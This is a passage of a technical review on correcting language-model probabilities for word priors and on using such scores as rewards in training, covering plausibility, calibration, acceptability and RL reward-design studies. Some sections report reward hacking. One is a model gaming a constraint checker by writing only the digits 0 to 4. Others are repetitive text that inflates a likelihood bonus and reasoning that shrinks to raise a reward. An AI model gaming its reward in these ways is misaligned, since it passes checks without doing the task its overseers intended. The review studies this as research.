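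Neither study applied a prior correction. The natural prior would be the probability of each colour word after a phrase such as "Most things are". Dividing by it would remove a general preference for, say, "white", but would help little with bananas, by the author's own calculation. The book counts put the odds of green to yellow bananas at 4.3 to 1. If writers use "green" twice as often as "yellow" for objects in general, the division lowers the odds to 2.2 to 1, and green remains more likely. A correction strong enough to make yellow more likely for bananas would also shift the odds for limes towards yellow by the same factor. The excess of "green" is specific to bananas, and dividing by a prior does not correct a reporting rate that varies with the context.

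### Impossible and unlikely events

Kauf and colleagues made a similar comparison for events. Their main set has pairs of sentences in which the two participants swap roles. In 128 pairs the swap usually makes the event impossible, as with "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129 it only makes the event unlikely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". People rated the plausibility of each sentence from 1 to 7. A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible version the higher score. The score was the sentence's log-probability, or a close equivalent for BERT and RoBERTa, which predict a word from the text on both sides.

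The researchers added 395 pairs that change the object, such as an actor winning an award or a battle, and 38 more with swapped roles, such as a cop arresting a criminal. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model got right.

| | Impossible (laptop) | Unlikely (nanny) | Unlikely (award) | Unlikely (cop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| MPT, 30 billion parameters | 97 | 84 | 93 | 89 |
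| GPT-J | 93 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| GPT-2 | 95 | 74 | 88 | 84 |
| RoBERTa | 98 | 78 | 91 | 79 |
| BERT | 95 | 77 | 86 | 89 |

Over-reporting of unusual events would produce this pattern. Suppose nannies tutor boys fifty times as often as boys tutor nannies, but people are fifty times as likely to write about a given case of a boy tutoring a nanny. Text then contains equal numbers of each, so training on it would not teach a model to rank either one higher. Over-reporting cannot have this effect in the laptop example, because the impossible event never happens and there are no cases to report. The bias would therefore worsen performance on pairs with an unlikely event, but not on pairs with an impossible one.

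Kauf and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, but they did not count how often the training text describes each event. Another possible explanation is that "buy" requires a living buyer, which a model can learn from any sentence about buying. The unlikely pairs were also less clear to people, whose ratings of the two versions differed by 0.38 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for the impossible pairs. This cannot be the full explanation, since ratings for the cop pair and similar ones differed by 0.76 and the models still averaged only 85%, although there were only 38 such pairs.

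The individual errors give mixed support for this explanation. Only two of the five models preferred "The principal scolded the child" to the reverse, which fits, because people are more likely to write about a child scolding a principal. But only one model preferred the lion chasing the tour guide to the guide chasing the lion, which doesn't fit, because newspapers would report the lion's chase. Kauf and colleagues suggest that the unusual spelling "tour-guide" may have caused that error. Shwartz and Choi provided more direct evidence in 2020 by repeating Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons with pretrained models. According to Liu and colleagues, Shwartz and Choi found that the models overestimated rare events and actions.

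Both versions of a swapped pair contain the same words, so subtracting each word's log-frequency changes both scores by the same amount and cannot change which is higher. On average the models got 22% of the nanny pairs wrong, and this correction would fix none of those errors.

None of these studies scored colours or events with PMI from a language model. The closest is a baseline that Kauf and colleagues computed from word counts in parsed text. It adds the PMI of the verb and its subject to the PMI of the verb and its object, with negative values set to zero. This baseline got 66% of the impossible pairs right and did no better than chance on the unlikely ones. It does not use language-model scores, so its poor results do not show whether correcting those scores would help.

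There is some reason to doubt that PMI scoring would help, though this argument, too, is the author's. PMI requires splitting the sentence into a context and an outcome, for instance "The boy tutored" and "the nanny", and taking the prior of "the nanny" after "Someone tutored". Nannies seldom have tutors, so this prior is small, and dividing by it raises the score. But the rarity of tutored nannies is part of what makes the sentence implausible, so the division would remove this evidence along with any over-reporting.

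### Odds stated in the prompt

Some prompts state the odds of each outcome, so a model's probabilities can also be checked without relying on people's estimates. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) wrote 165,000 problems about drawing coloured marbles from a bag, 33,600 word problems (such as whether lightning strikes a spruce or a cedar in a grove of both) and 4,500 problems about picking a number from a range. They call a model "calibrated" if its probabilities match the stated odds. They tested eight open models, each with and without instruction tuning, and four commercial ones, and measured how far the models' probabilities were from the correct ones. They instructed the tuned models to follow the numbers but applied no prior correction.

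When a problem described a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, although the correct figure is 50.2%. Other models' answers depended less on the numbers. GPT-4o-mini often chose the colour named first in the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B often chose the one named second. The colour words also affected the answers, since GPT-4o-mini tended towards the first colour when the second was white. Lovering and colleagues also report an effect of training-data frequency, but it involves the frequency of the numbers (those ending in 5 are more common than those ending in 7) rather than of the events.

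Instruction tuning made the models put more of their probability on valid answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on the marble problems, the share rose from 38% to 80%. But tuning also concentrated that probability too heavily on one valid answer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A prior correction could reduce some of these errors. A preference for the first option or for a particular colour word acts as an offset, which one could estimate by removing the numbers from the prompt and keeping the options in the same order. Subtracting an offset could not correct the 99.7% probability, however. A model that always favours the larger number errs towards red when there are 99 red marbles and towards blue when there are 99 blue ones, so any constant shift that improves one answer makes the other worse. Correcting both answers requires shrinking the log odds towards zero,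 in this case from 5.8 to 0.01.

These results also matter for restoring the base rate that dividing by a prior removes. A designer might state the base rate in the prompt, for example that one cooking accident in a thousand is a fire. If a model cannot turn counts of 98 and 99 marbles into roughly even odds, it is safer to multiply by the base rate outside the model.

### Comparing PMI with people's answers

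*PromptNCE*, the method that estimates PMI from multiple-choice questions, has a human standard of a different sort. Its developers calculated PMI from what people had answered in three existing datasets:

- In a word-association experiment, participants saw a cue and gave the first word that came to mind. After "shove", 94% said "push", which makes up only 0.05% of responses over all cues, so the PMI is log (0.94 / 0.0005) = 7.5.
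- In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- In GoEmotions, three to five people per comment labelled Reddit comments with any of 28 emotions.

The method prompts a model to state probabilities in its answer, so it works with commercial models that do not provide access to their internal probabilities. The model can also assign probability to "other", so the candidate labels' probabilities need not add up to 100%. A second prompt gives four examples of the data and requests an estimate of how common the label is in the dataset. The two estimates together give the PMI.

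The table shows rank correlations for Claude Sonnet 4 on 500 pairs from each dataset. The first column of results shows the correlation between people's answers and the estimates of P(y | x) alone. For the last column, the pairs are ranked by how rare the label is in the dataset, without using the input.

| Dataset | P(y \| x) alone | PMI | PMI with true base rates | Rarity of the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
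| Word association | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| GoEmotions | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.80 | 0.78 | about the same | about 0 |

The highest correlation any of the prompting methods achieved for PMI was 0.78, on ChaosNLI. On the other two datasets, *PromptNCE* identifies the base-rate estimate as the main weakness, and replacing that estimate with the true value helped considerably.

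The last column gives a baseline for those gains, using only the rarity of each response. On word association, this baseline reaches 0.86 without the cue, and adding Claude's judgment of the cue raises it to 0.88. On GoEmotions, rarity alone does better than the combination, if the two figures cover comparable pairs. When outcomes differ greatly in their priors, most of the variation in PMI comes from the denominator, so a high correlation with human-derived PMI may show little more than a good estimate of the prior.

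Claude's ranking errors were also consistent. When the developers asked Claude directly about P(y | x) ten times for each of 50 word pairs, the rankings from different runs correlated at 0.86 with one another but only at about 0.43 with people's answers, so averaging more runs would mostly reproduce the same mistakes. Adding three or eight worked examples did not consistently improve the rankings.

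The base rate in these experiments is the frequency of a label in one dataset, which a model cannot look up. A model may encode how common "push" is in English but not how often participants gave it as a response. Its general estimate of how common fires are could be just as far from the recorded rate in a particular kitchen. Because the study uses PMI as its standard, the correlations measure how well a model estimates lift, not how well it predicts what happens.

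### Adjusting for word frequency

The work on acceptability goes further, because it applies a prior correction and checks its size against human judgments. Linguists ask speakers how natural a sentence sounds, and speakers rate "It seems a cat to be in the tree" well below average. A model's log-probability is a poor stand-in for such ratings because, as with plausibility, it also reflects sentence length and word frequency. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, recounts how he, Lau and Clark compared several adjustments in 2017. The most successful was the *syntactic log-odds ratio*, or SLOR:

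SLOR = [ log P(S) − log P_u(S) ] / |S|

P(S) is the model's probability for the sentence, |S| is its length, and P_u(S) is the product of the frequencies of its words. The numerator has the same form as PMI, with P_u(S) as the prior. This is the probability the sentence would have if its words occurred independently, so it reflects how common the words are but not how they combine. SLOR scores from a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, had a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings.

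SLOR subtracts the whole of the log prior. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested whether that is the right amount. Their alternative, MORCELA, has two adjustable numbers:

MORCELA = [ log P(S) − β log P_u(S) + γ ] / |S|

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is SLOR. β sets the strength of the adjustment, as in the partial corrections described earlier, and γ changes how much the score depends on length. Both were estimated by linear regression on ratings of 1,450 sentences from a linguistics journal, separately for each of sixteen models in the Pythia and OPT families. The table gives some of the results.

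| Model | Parameters | Best β | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| OPT | 125 million | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OPT | 30 billion | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The best β was below 1 for all sixteen models, so the standard adjustment overcorrects. The best β tended to fall as models grew, but even for the largest it was over 60% of the full subtraction. For comparison, the ratings of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.86.

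Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the trend to how larger models handle rare words. The name of a chemical compound is rare in general but common enough in a scientific article, and a model that uses context well gives it a reasonable probability there. Measurements on about 100 million tokens of text supported this explanation, since the Pythia models that predicted rare tokens better generally had a lower β.

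Subtracting the full log-frequency can overcorrect a larger model's scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose "ruined" is 20 times as frequent as "spoilt", a difference of 3.0 in natural log-frequency. A small model that ignores the context scores "the meal was spoilt" 3.0 points below "the meal was ruined", and full subtraction makes them equal. A larger model that accounts for how well "spoilt" suits a meal scores it only 2.0 points lower. Full subtraction then puts "spoilt" 1.0 point ahead, while subtracting 0.65 of the log-frequency (β = 0.65) leaves the two nearly level.

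For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, MORCELA raised the correlation by about 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over the raw log-probability. Most of the gain over SLOR came from correcting how it treats length. Compared with SLOR, fitting the length term γ alone reduced the squared error by 20%, while fitting the frequency term β alone reduced it by only 1%. Fitting both reduced it by 26%, so fitting β helped more once γ was also fitted.

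Lappin reports that the best adjustment for BERT and XLNet had no frequency term. This adjustment, PenLP, divides the log-probability by a function of length, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.70 to 0.74. He also describes a 2026 study by Jang and colleagues in which open models' normalized log-probabilities correlated with ratings at 0.72 to 0.79. For InternVL3-8B, the correlation was 0.72 using log-probabilities and 0.88 when the researchers asked the model for a rating. These studies used different sentences, so their figures cannot be used to rank the methods against MORCELA. The InternVL3-8B result does suggest that asking a model for a judgment can work better than adjusting its score.

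The fitted values of β apply only to wording. Tjuatja and colleagues used only pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that were equally plausible, so the likelihood of the events did not affect the comparison. A β of 0.65 therefore can't be used to decide how much of a prior to subtract when people write about kitchen fires out of proportion to how often they happen.

### Fitting a correction for events

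Full subtraction is an assumption about how strongly the prior distorts the scores. For acceptability it was wrong by an amount that depended on the model, and the researchers could tell only because they had people's ratings. The same approach could in principle work for events. (What follows is the author's proposal.)

A designer would collect the real frequencies of several dozen household accidents in various contexts, obtain the model's score and prior for each, and fit

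log (real frequency) ≈ a log P(y | x) − b log P(y | domain) + d

The best β is then b / a. A value near 1 would support PMI, and a value near 0 would support the raw score. β could also be negative, as in the earlier kitchen example. The designer would have to repeat the fit for each new model, since β differed so much between models in the acceptability study.

A single β captures only the average relation between the prior and the error. If people over-report aeroplane crashes far more than other events with a similar prior, most of the error for aeroplane crashes will remain after the fit. The designer should therefore test the formula on accidents that were not used to fit β.

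Ratings are cheaper to collect than real frequencies, but they are not always a safe substitute. They are suitable for sentence acceptability, which raters can judge for themselves, and for the colour of bananas, which raters have seen. But most people know about house fires and aeroplane crashes mainly from what others say and write. Kauf and colleagues cite research on blind people, whose beliefs about the colours of animals match the inadequate information in what sighted people say. Someone who has never seen a kitchen fire is in a similar position, and fitting β to that person's ratings would build the reporting bias into the correction. Insurance records would be better for fires, but they omit spoilt meals, so the designer would need a log of everything that went wrong in a sample of real kitchens.

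## Training experiments that use corrected scores as rewards

On a multiple-choice test, a score only has to rank options that are fixed in advance. An agent trained on the score can search for new outcomes that score higher, so an error that rarely matters on a test may come to dominate the agent's behaviour. Some corrections, however, have no effect on training.

### When a correction changes what an agent learns

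A *policy* is the rule that gives an agent's probability of each action in each situation. The usual way to train a policy is to try an action *y* in a situation *x*, observe the reward r(x, y), and adjust the policy along the *policy gradient*, which is the average of

r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the policy's probability for the action, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of adjustment that makes the action more likely. Now add a term b(x) to every reward, which depends on the situation but not on the action. It contributes

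Σ_y π(y | x) b(x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b(x) ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = 0

because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. On average, the added term has no effect on what the agent learns. Training methods for language models often make this exact. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the method compares each reward with the group's average, which removes whatever the rewards have in common.

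A prior that differs between outcomes does not cancel. Suppose a kitchen robot has time for only one of two jobs, and its reward is the score a language model gives a description of the result after a prompt about a careful cook. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Log-score | Log-prior | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kitchen was tidy | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| The copper pans gleamed | −4 | −6 | +2 |

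The robot learns to tidy up when rewarded with the raw score and to polish the pans when rewarded with the corrected score. Subtracting 3 from both outcomes' scores would not have changed what it learned. A partial correction also reverses the preference if its strength β exceeds 0.4, the value at which both outcomes score −1.6. Whether polishing is the better choice depends on why "the kitchen was tidy" has such a high prior. The correction helps if the phrase is merely common, but if the prior is high because most careful cooks achieve tidiness, the correction removes something the designer wanted to reward.

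The harm is limited when there are only two outcomes, but a real robot can bring about thousands, and outcomes with lower priors can reach higher PMI. Suppose the robot discovers that balancing a ladle on the tap yields a description with a log-score of −15 and a log-prior of −20. The corrected score is +5, the best so far, although the model assigns the outcome an extremely low probability for a careful cook. Setting a minimum of 10⁻⁵ for the prior, the upper end of the range King and Flanigan used, would raise the log-prior to −11.5 and reduce the ladle's score to −3.5.

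Adding or subtracting a constant from the rewards cancels out only if the total change is the same whatever the agent does. If a robot receives a reward at every step and can choose when to stop, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers its total by 10 for a ten-step job and by 50 for a fifty-step job, so it will learn to finish early. Limiting rewards to a minimum or maximum value can also prevent the cancellation.

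### Reasoning models rewarded for a known answer

The training experiments closest to this question concern language models that learn to reason, not agents that act in an environment. In a common method, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward if a checking program accepts the answer. Such programs work well in mathematics but often reject correct free-text answers because they cannot recognize every valid phrasing.

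Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the checking program with a language-model score. They kept the model's reasoning, replaced its answer with the correct one from the training data, and computed the model's probability for each token of the correct answer. The reward was the mean of these probabilities. The ordinary language-model score is their product, which one unlikely token can dominate. For tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55.

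The correction subtracts the same score computed without any reasoning:

reward = r − r′, with negative results set to 0

Here r is the mean probability of the correct answer after the reasoning, and r′ is its mean probability directly after the question. Subtracting r′ is meant to remove the influence of the question and the answer, so that the reward reflects only what the reasoning added. This resembles the PMI between the reasoning and the answer, but it subtracts mean probabilities instead of log probabilities.

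Yu and colleagues trained three models on non-mathematical questions, using 77,000 questions in the main experiments. They tested the trained models on four general and three mathematical benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | Starting model | Trained with rule-based checker | Trained with RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
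| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

The probability reward also agreed well with human judgment. People marked eight responses to each of 50 general questions as right or wrong, and Yu and colleagues measured how often each reward ranked a right response above a wrong one. The rule-based checker did so 61% of the time, and a model trained to check answers did so 69% of the time. The probability reward did better than both, even with a model of half a billion parameters.

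When Qwen was trained without the subtraction, its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5% to 54.1% on Minerva, a mathematics test. Using the product in place of the mean lowered accuracy much more, to 33.5% on TheoremQA and 34.2% on Minerva. TheoremQA has 747 questions, so one pass through the test has a standard error of nearly two points. The subtraction plausibly helps, but the gain is too small to be certain.

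The benefit is also unlikely to come from removing a frequency bias. (This argument is the author's.) Each question has one correct answer, so r′ is the same for all eight of the model's responses to it. If training compares responses within the group, as GRPO does, subtracting r′ alone changes nothing. The subtraction can affect training only through the rule that sets negative rewards to zero and through a filter that drops questions whose rewards vary too little. The following invented group has r′ = 0.5.

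| Response | r | Relative to group mean | r − r′ | With negatives set to 0 | Relative to group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.225 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.125 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.075 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 | +0.275 | +0.3 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

Without the cut-off, subtracting r′ from r does not change how far each reward is from the mean. With the cut-off, all responses whose reasoning is worse than no reasoning receive the same reward, zero. The standard deviation of the rewards also falls from 0.19 to 0.12, so the filter is more likely to drop the question. If every response is worse than no reasoning, the model learns nothing from the question. These changes may be sensible, but they would work in the same way if every correct answer used equally common words.

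### Probability or log-probability

Yu and colleagues rewarded probabilities, while PMI uses logarithms. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared the two on a Llama and a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters each. None of their rewards subtracts the score without reasoning. For the log-probability reward, this omission makes no difference. A PMI reward for the reasoning *z* would be

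log P(answer | question, z) − log P(answer | question)

The subtracted term is the same for all the reasoning that the model writes for one question, and the training method compares responses to the same question. If training treats the term as a constant and does not adjust the model to change it, the PMI reward is equivalent to the log-probability reward. In that case, the experiments also indicate what a PMI reward would achieve in this setting.

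The next table shows the results on MATH, a set of short-answer mathematics problems. "Top" is the accuracy when the model always picks its most probable token, and "sampled" is the accuracy when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Llama: top | Llama: sampled | Qwen: top | Qwen: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 42.7 | 41.4 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
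| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 47.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 56.8 | 44.2 |

All four rewards led to similar accuracy when the model picked its most probable tokens. Sampling lowered accuracy most with the log-probability reward. The logarithm heavily penalizes a near-zero probability for the correct answer, so the model learns to spread some probability over every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

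For long answers, such as proofs and responses to general instructions, the chance of reproducing a reference answer word for word is almost zero. The plain probability reward is therefore almost zero too, and in most of these runs the models barely improved. The log-probability reward still reflects small gains, since a rise from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁹ counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. With it, the models learned to predict long answers about as well as models that had simply trained on those answers, but they did so by giving up reasoning. On proofs, Llama's average reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting.

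Kwiatkowski and colleagues have only a partial explanation. Before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the correct answer, so shorter reasoning initially tended to earn a higher reward. Measures that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. Using PMI as a reward for reasoning is therefore risky, because a model can raise its score by removing reasoning that makes the correct answer less probable.

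### Comparing a right answer with wrong ones

The rewards above measure only how probable the right answer becomes. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, added wrong answers to the comparison and scored individual steps of a solution. Their score for a step *s* in answering a question *q* is

[ log P(A | q, s) − log P(A | q) ] − average of [ log P(Ã | q, s) − log P(Ã | q) ]

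where A is the right answer and the average is over several wrong answers Ã. Each bracket is a PMI. The score, which they call contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI), is high if a step makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

They used it to label the steps of 80,000 solutions to math problems and trained a second model, called a *process reward model*, to predict the labels. Two tests show what each part of the formula contributes. The first column below gives the probability that the reward model scores a correct step above an incorrect one (guessing would give 0.5). The second gives the accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, when the reward model picks the best of eight solutions.

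| Part of the formula used | Correct step ranked higher | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 0.419 | 41.6 |
| Wrong answers only | 0.725 | 40.8 |
| Both | 0.765 | 50.4 |

Scoring steps with the right answer alone gives ordinary PMI, which already subtracts the prior. It did worse than guessing at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a step can make the right answer more likely without helping the model to reject misleading steps. Another, simpler cause may be that any number becomes a more likely continuation as a solution approaches its end. If a step raises the log-probability of every candidate answer by 2.0, its PMI with the right answer is 2.0, but its CPMI is zero. Subtracting a prior measured before the step cannot remove this effect, because the step itself causes it.

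Within one question, the two prior terms, log P(A | q) and the average of log P(Ã | q), are the same for every step, so they do not affect which step scores highest. They can affect comparisons between questions, because the reward model is trained on labels from all the questions together. The ablation does not isolate that effect, because each variant keeps the prior term for the answers it uses.

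The method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than the usual alternative, which completes each partial solution several times and counts how often the answer is correct. The resulting reward model was also slightly better at ranking steps (0.765 against 0.759). But Lee and colleagues used the reward model only to judge finished solutions, not to train a policy, so it is still unknown how a policy trained with it would raise its CPMI.

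In the kitchen example, the contrast would be between "fire" and "spoilt meal". As shown in the theory section, the difference between their PMIs is unaffected by a constant reporting rate, but it is also unaffected by the base rate, so it does not help the designer estimate which accident is more likely.

### What models do to raise their likelihood

When a model is scored on text it writes, training can change that text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests with an added constraint that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The program checks only the constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well without a constraint, but when one was added, it wrote little more than the digits 0 to 4, and the program gave it full marks.

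Yoon and colleagues analyse the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, a constraint *c* and a response *y*,

log P(y | x, c) = log P(c | y, x) + log P(y | x) − log P(c | x)

The last term does not depend on the response, so it cannot affect which response is best. The checking program stands in for the first term on the right. Nothing in its reward stands in for log P(y | x), the likelihood of the response given the request alone. They therefore tried adding a small bonus for that likelihood:

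reward = checker's score + 0.1 × exp(average log-likelihood per token)

The response earned the bonus only if it met at least one constraint. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

| Training reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
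| Checker only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker plus likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the bonus, the average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, and the share of distinct two-token sequences in its responses fell from 71% to 18%. Repetition reliably produces probable text because a phrase that has already appeared several times is very likely to appear again. The incentive was small: the average bonus rose only from about 0.02 to 0.05, while meeting all the constraints gave a reward of 1.

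The bonus accounts for only a quarter of a point of the decline, because training with the checker alone had already reduced quality to 2.16. The bonus also made the responses long and repetitive, whereas the checker alone had made them short and improbable.

The checker-only result also bears on PMI. (What follows is the author's inference.) Rearranging the formula above gives

log P(c | y, x) = log [ P(y | x, c) / P(y | x) ] + log P(c | x)

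The first term on the right is the PMI between the response and the constraint, and the last term is the same for every response. Rewarding only whether a response meets the constraint is therefore roughly the same as rewarding PMI, which divides out the prior of the response. Training on this reward produced text that met the constraint but was otherwise a poor answer, much as the robot balanced a ladle on the tap. The comparison with PMI is loose because a program's pass-or-fail output is a crude substitute for a probability. Still, it suggests that including the prior in a reward helps keep a policy close to sensible behaviour.

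CALIF, the remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose, aims to keep likelihood within a range. Before training, the model writes one response with the constraint and one without it, and their likelihoods given the request alone set the lower and upper limits, respectively. A response that meets a constraint earns a fixed bonus if its likelihood lies between the limits. Below the lower limit, it keeps the checker's score but gets no bonus, and above the upper limit, it gets nothing. The limits are the same for every response to a prompt, but they do not cancel because they determine which responses earn a reward.

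Removing the upper limit lowered quality to 3.51 and increased response length to 780 tokens. Without the lower limit, quality was 2.16, no better than with the checker alone. Averaged over five model configurations, CALIF raised the share of constraints met from 27.0% to 34.6% while maintaining quality (4.51 before training, 4.59 after). Training with the checker alone raised the share to 44.9% but lowered quality to 2.96.

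CALIF is "calibrated" only in that reference responses set its limits. It does not compare the model's priors for different outcomes. Limits like these would stop a kitchen robot from pursuing outcomes whose descriptions are extremely rare or extremely predictable, but a description of a kitchen fire in ordinary words could fall well within them.

### Subtracting the score of another model

The corrections so far get the prior from the same model by giving it a prompt with less information. Another option is to give the same prompt to a different model:

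reward = log P_trained(y | x) − log P_reference(y | x)

The reference is usually an earlier version of the trained model. Both terms depend on the response, so the subtracted term does not cancel out in training.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, used this log-ratio to improve chat models. They trained each model to imitate 100,000 example responses and saved a copy halfway through. The reward for each token was the final model's log-probability minus that of the halfway copy, so it measured what the model had learned in the second half of training. They then trained the model further on this reward with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the result to the imitation-trained model on AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions. A value of 50 means no improvement.

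| Model | With the reference subtracted | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 50.6 |

Subtracting a model-based baseline clearly helped here, but Li and colleagues attribute the gain to length. With the raw score, every extra token lowers the total, so the model learns to stop early. At −1.0 per token, a reply of 10 tokens scores −10 and a reply of 50 tokens scores −50. If the reference model gives the same tokens −1.1 each, subtracting its score changes the totals to +1 and +5, so the short reply no longer scores higher. The experiment did not test whether the subtraction also removes a preference for common words.

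It probably removes some of that preference, because both models learned from largely the same text. For the same reason, it would also cancel much of what both models learned about kitchen fires, including the over-reporting and any correct information about how often fires happen. The choice of reference model matters too, as the choice of domain premise does in PMI. A copy from about halfway through training worked best. A copy from near the end differed so little from the final model that the rewards were close to zero, while a very early copy made the rewards noisy.

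The same formula defines an *implicit reward model*, which learns from pairs of responses in which one is labelled better. Training raises the log-ratio of the better response above that of the worse one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares this model with an explicit reward model, which adds a small component that converts the language model's internal representation of a response into a score.

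In a controlled test, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as better, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

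The likely cause resembles surface form competition. Making one wording more probable takes probability away from other wordings that could appear in the same place, even those with the same meaning. If training raises the probability of "I agree", then "That is true" may become less probable. Subtracting the reference score does not prevent this, because the reference stays fixed while the trained model changes. In PMI, a preference for one wording cancels only if it is equally strong in the numerator and the denominator, and training changes it only in the numerator.

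The experiment with eight short responses is an extreme case. A more realistic experiment used six models and a general set of better and worse chat responses. Implicit reward models were again less accurate than explicit ones on reworded or translated responses, but they did as well or better when the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics or code. The main conclusions about explicit models also held for reward models that score a response by the probability of "Yes" as the answer to whether it is good. A yes/no question may therefore be less sensitive to wording than a log-ratio for judging a robot's behaviour, though it still needs a correction for any general bias towards "Yes".

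### Agents in environments

None of these experiments involved an agent acting in a physical or simulated world. Some researchers use language-model scores with such agents, but mostly to choose actions rather than as rewards. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) introduced GLAM in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moves through a grid of rooms that a program describes in text. For each available action, such as "turn left" or "pick up", the language model computes the probability that those words follow a description of the situation. Rescaling these probabilities gives the agent's policy, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model.

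In GLAM, the agent receives its reward from the environment for completing its task. If the model gives "turn left" too high a probability because the phrase is common, the agent will turn left too often at first, but training can correct this because the agent receives no reward for the extra turns. A frequency bias is therefore less serious in a policy than in a reward. It can still slow learning if the model gives a useful action such a low probability that the agent rarely tries it.

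Action names also differ in length, and longer names tend to have lower probabilities. To correct for this, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, used TWOSOME, which divides each action's log-probability by its number of tokens or words before comparing actions. They tested it in a cooking game and a simulated household. The two versions differ when a rare word is split into several tokens. Suppose "skillet" is two tokens with log-probabilities of −6.0 and −0.1, the second being easy to predict from the first. The average is −3.05 per token but −6.1 per word, so dividing by tokens makes the word look more probable only because it is split into several tokens.

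Neither version corrects for frequency. In the invented kitchen scores at the start, dividing by length reduces the lead of "the meal was ruined" over "the meal was spoilt" from 3.0 to 0.75 but doesn't eliminate it. Subtracting each action's log-probability after a neutral prompt could remove the preference, but as usual this risks favouring actions with very small priors.

A correction for image-based rewards comes closer to a domain premise. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors, to reward an agent according to how closely an image of its state matched a description of the goal, such as a humanoid robot kneeling. Their *goal-baseline regularization* adds a neutral description, such as a humanoid robot, and projects the image vector partly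 or fully onto the line between the two descriptions. This reduces the influence of features unrelated to the difference between them, such as the background. Like a domain premise, the neutral description specifies only the type of scene. But vector similarity is not a probability, and the method does not estimate how common an outcome is, in text or in the world.

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to apply PMI or contextual calibration to the rewards an agent receives for outcomes in an environment. The designs of Kwon and colleagues and of ELLM would both allow such an experiment, but neither study corrected the model's scores for its prior.

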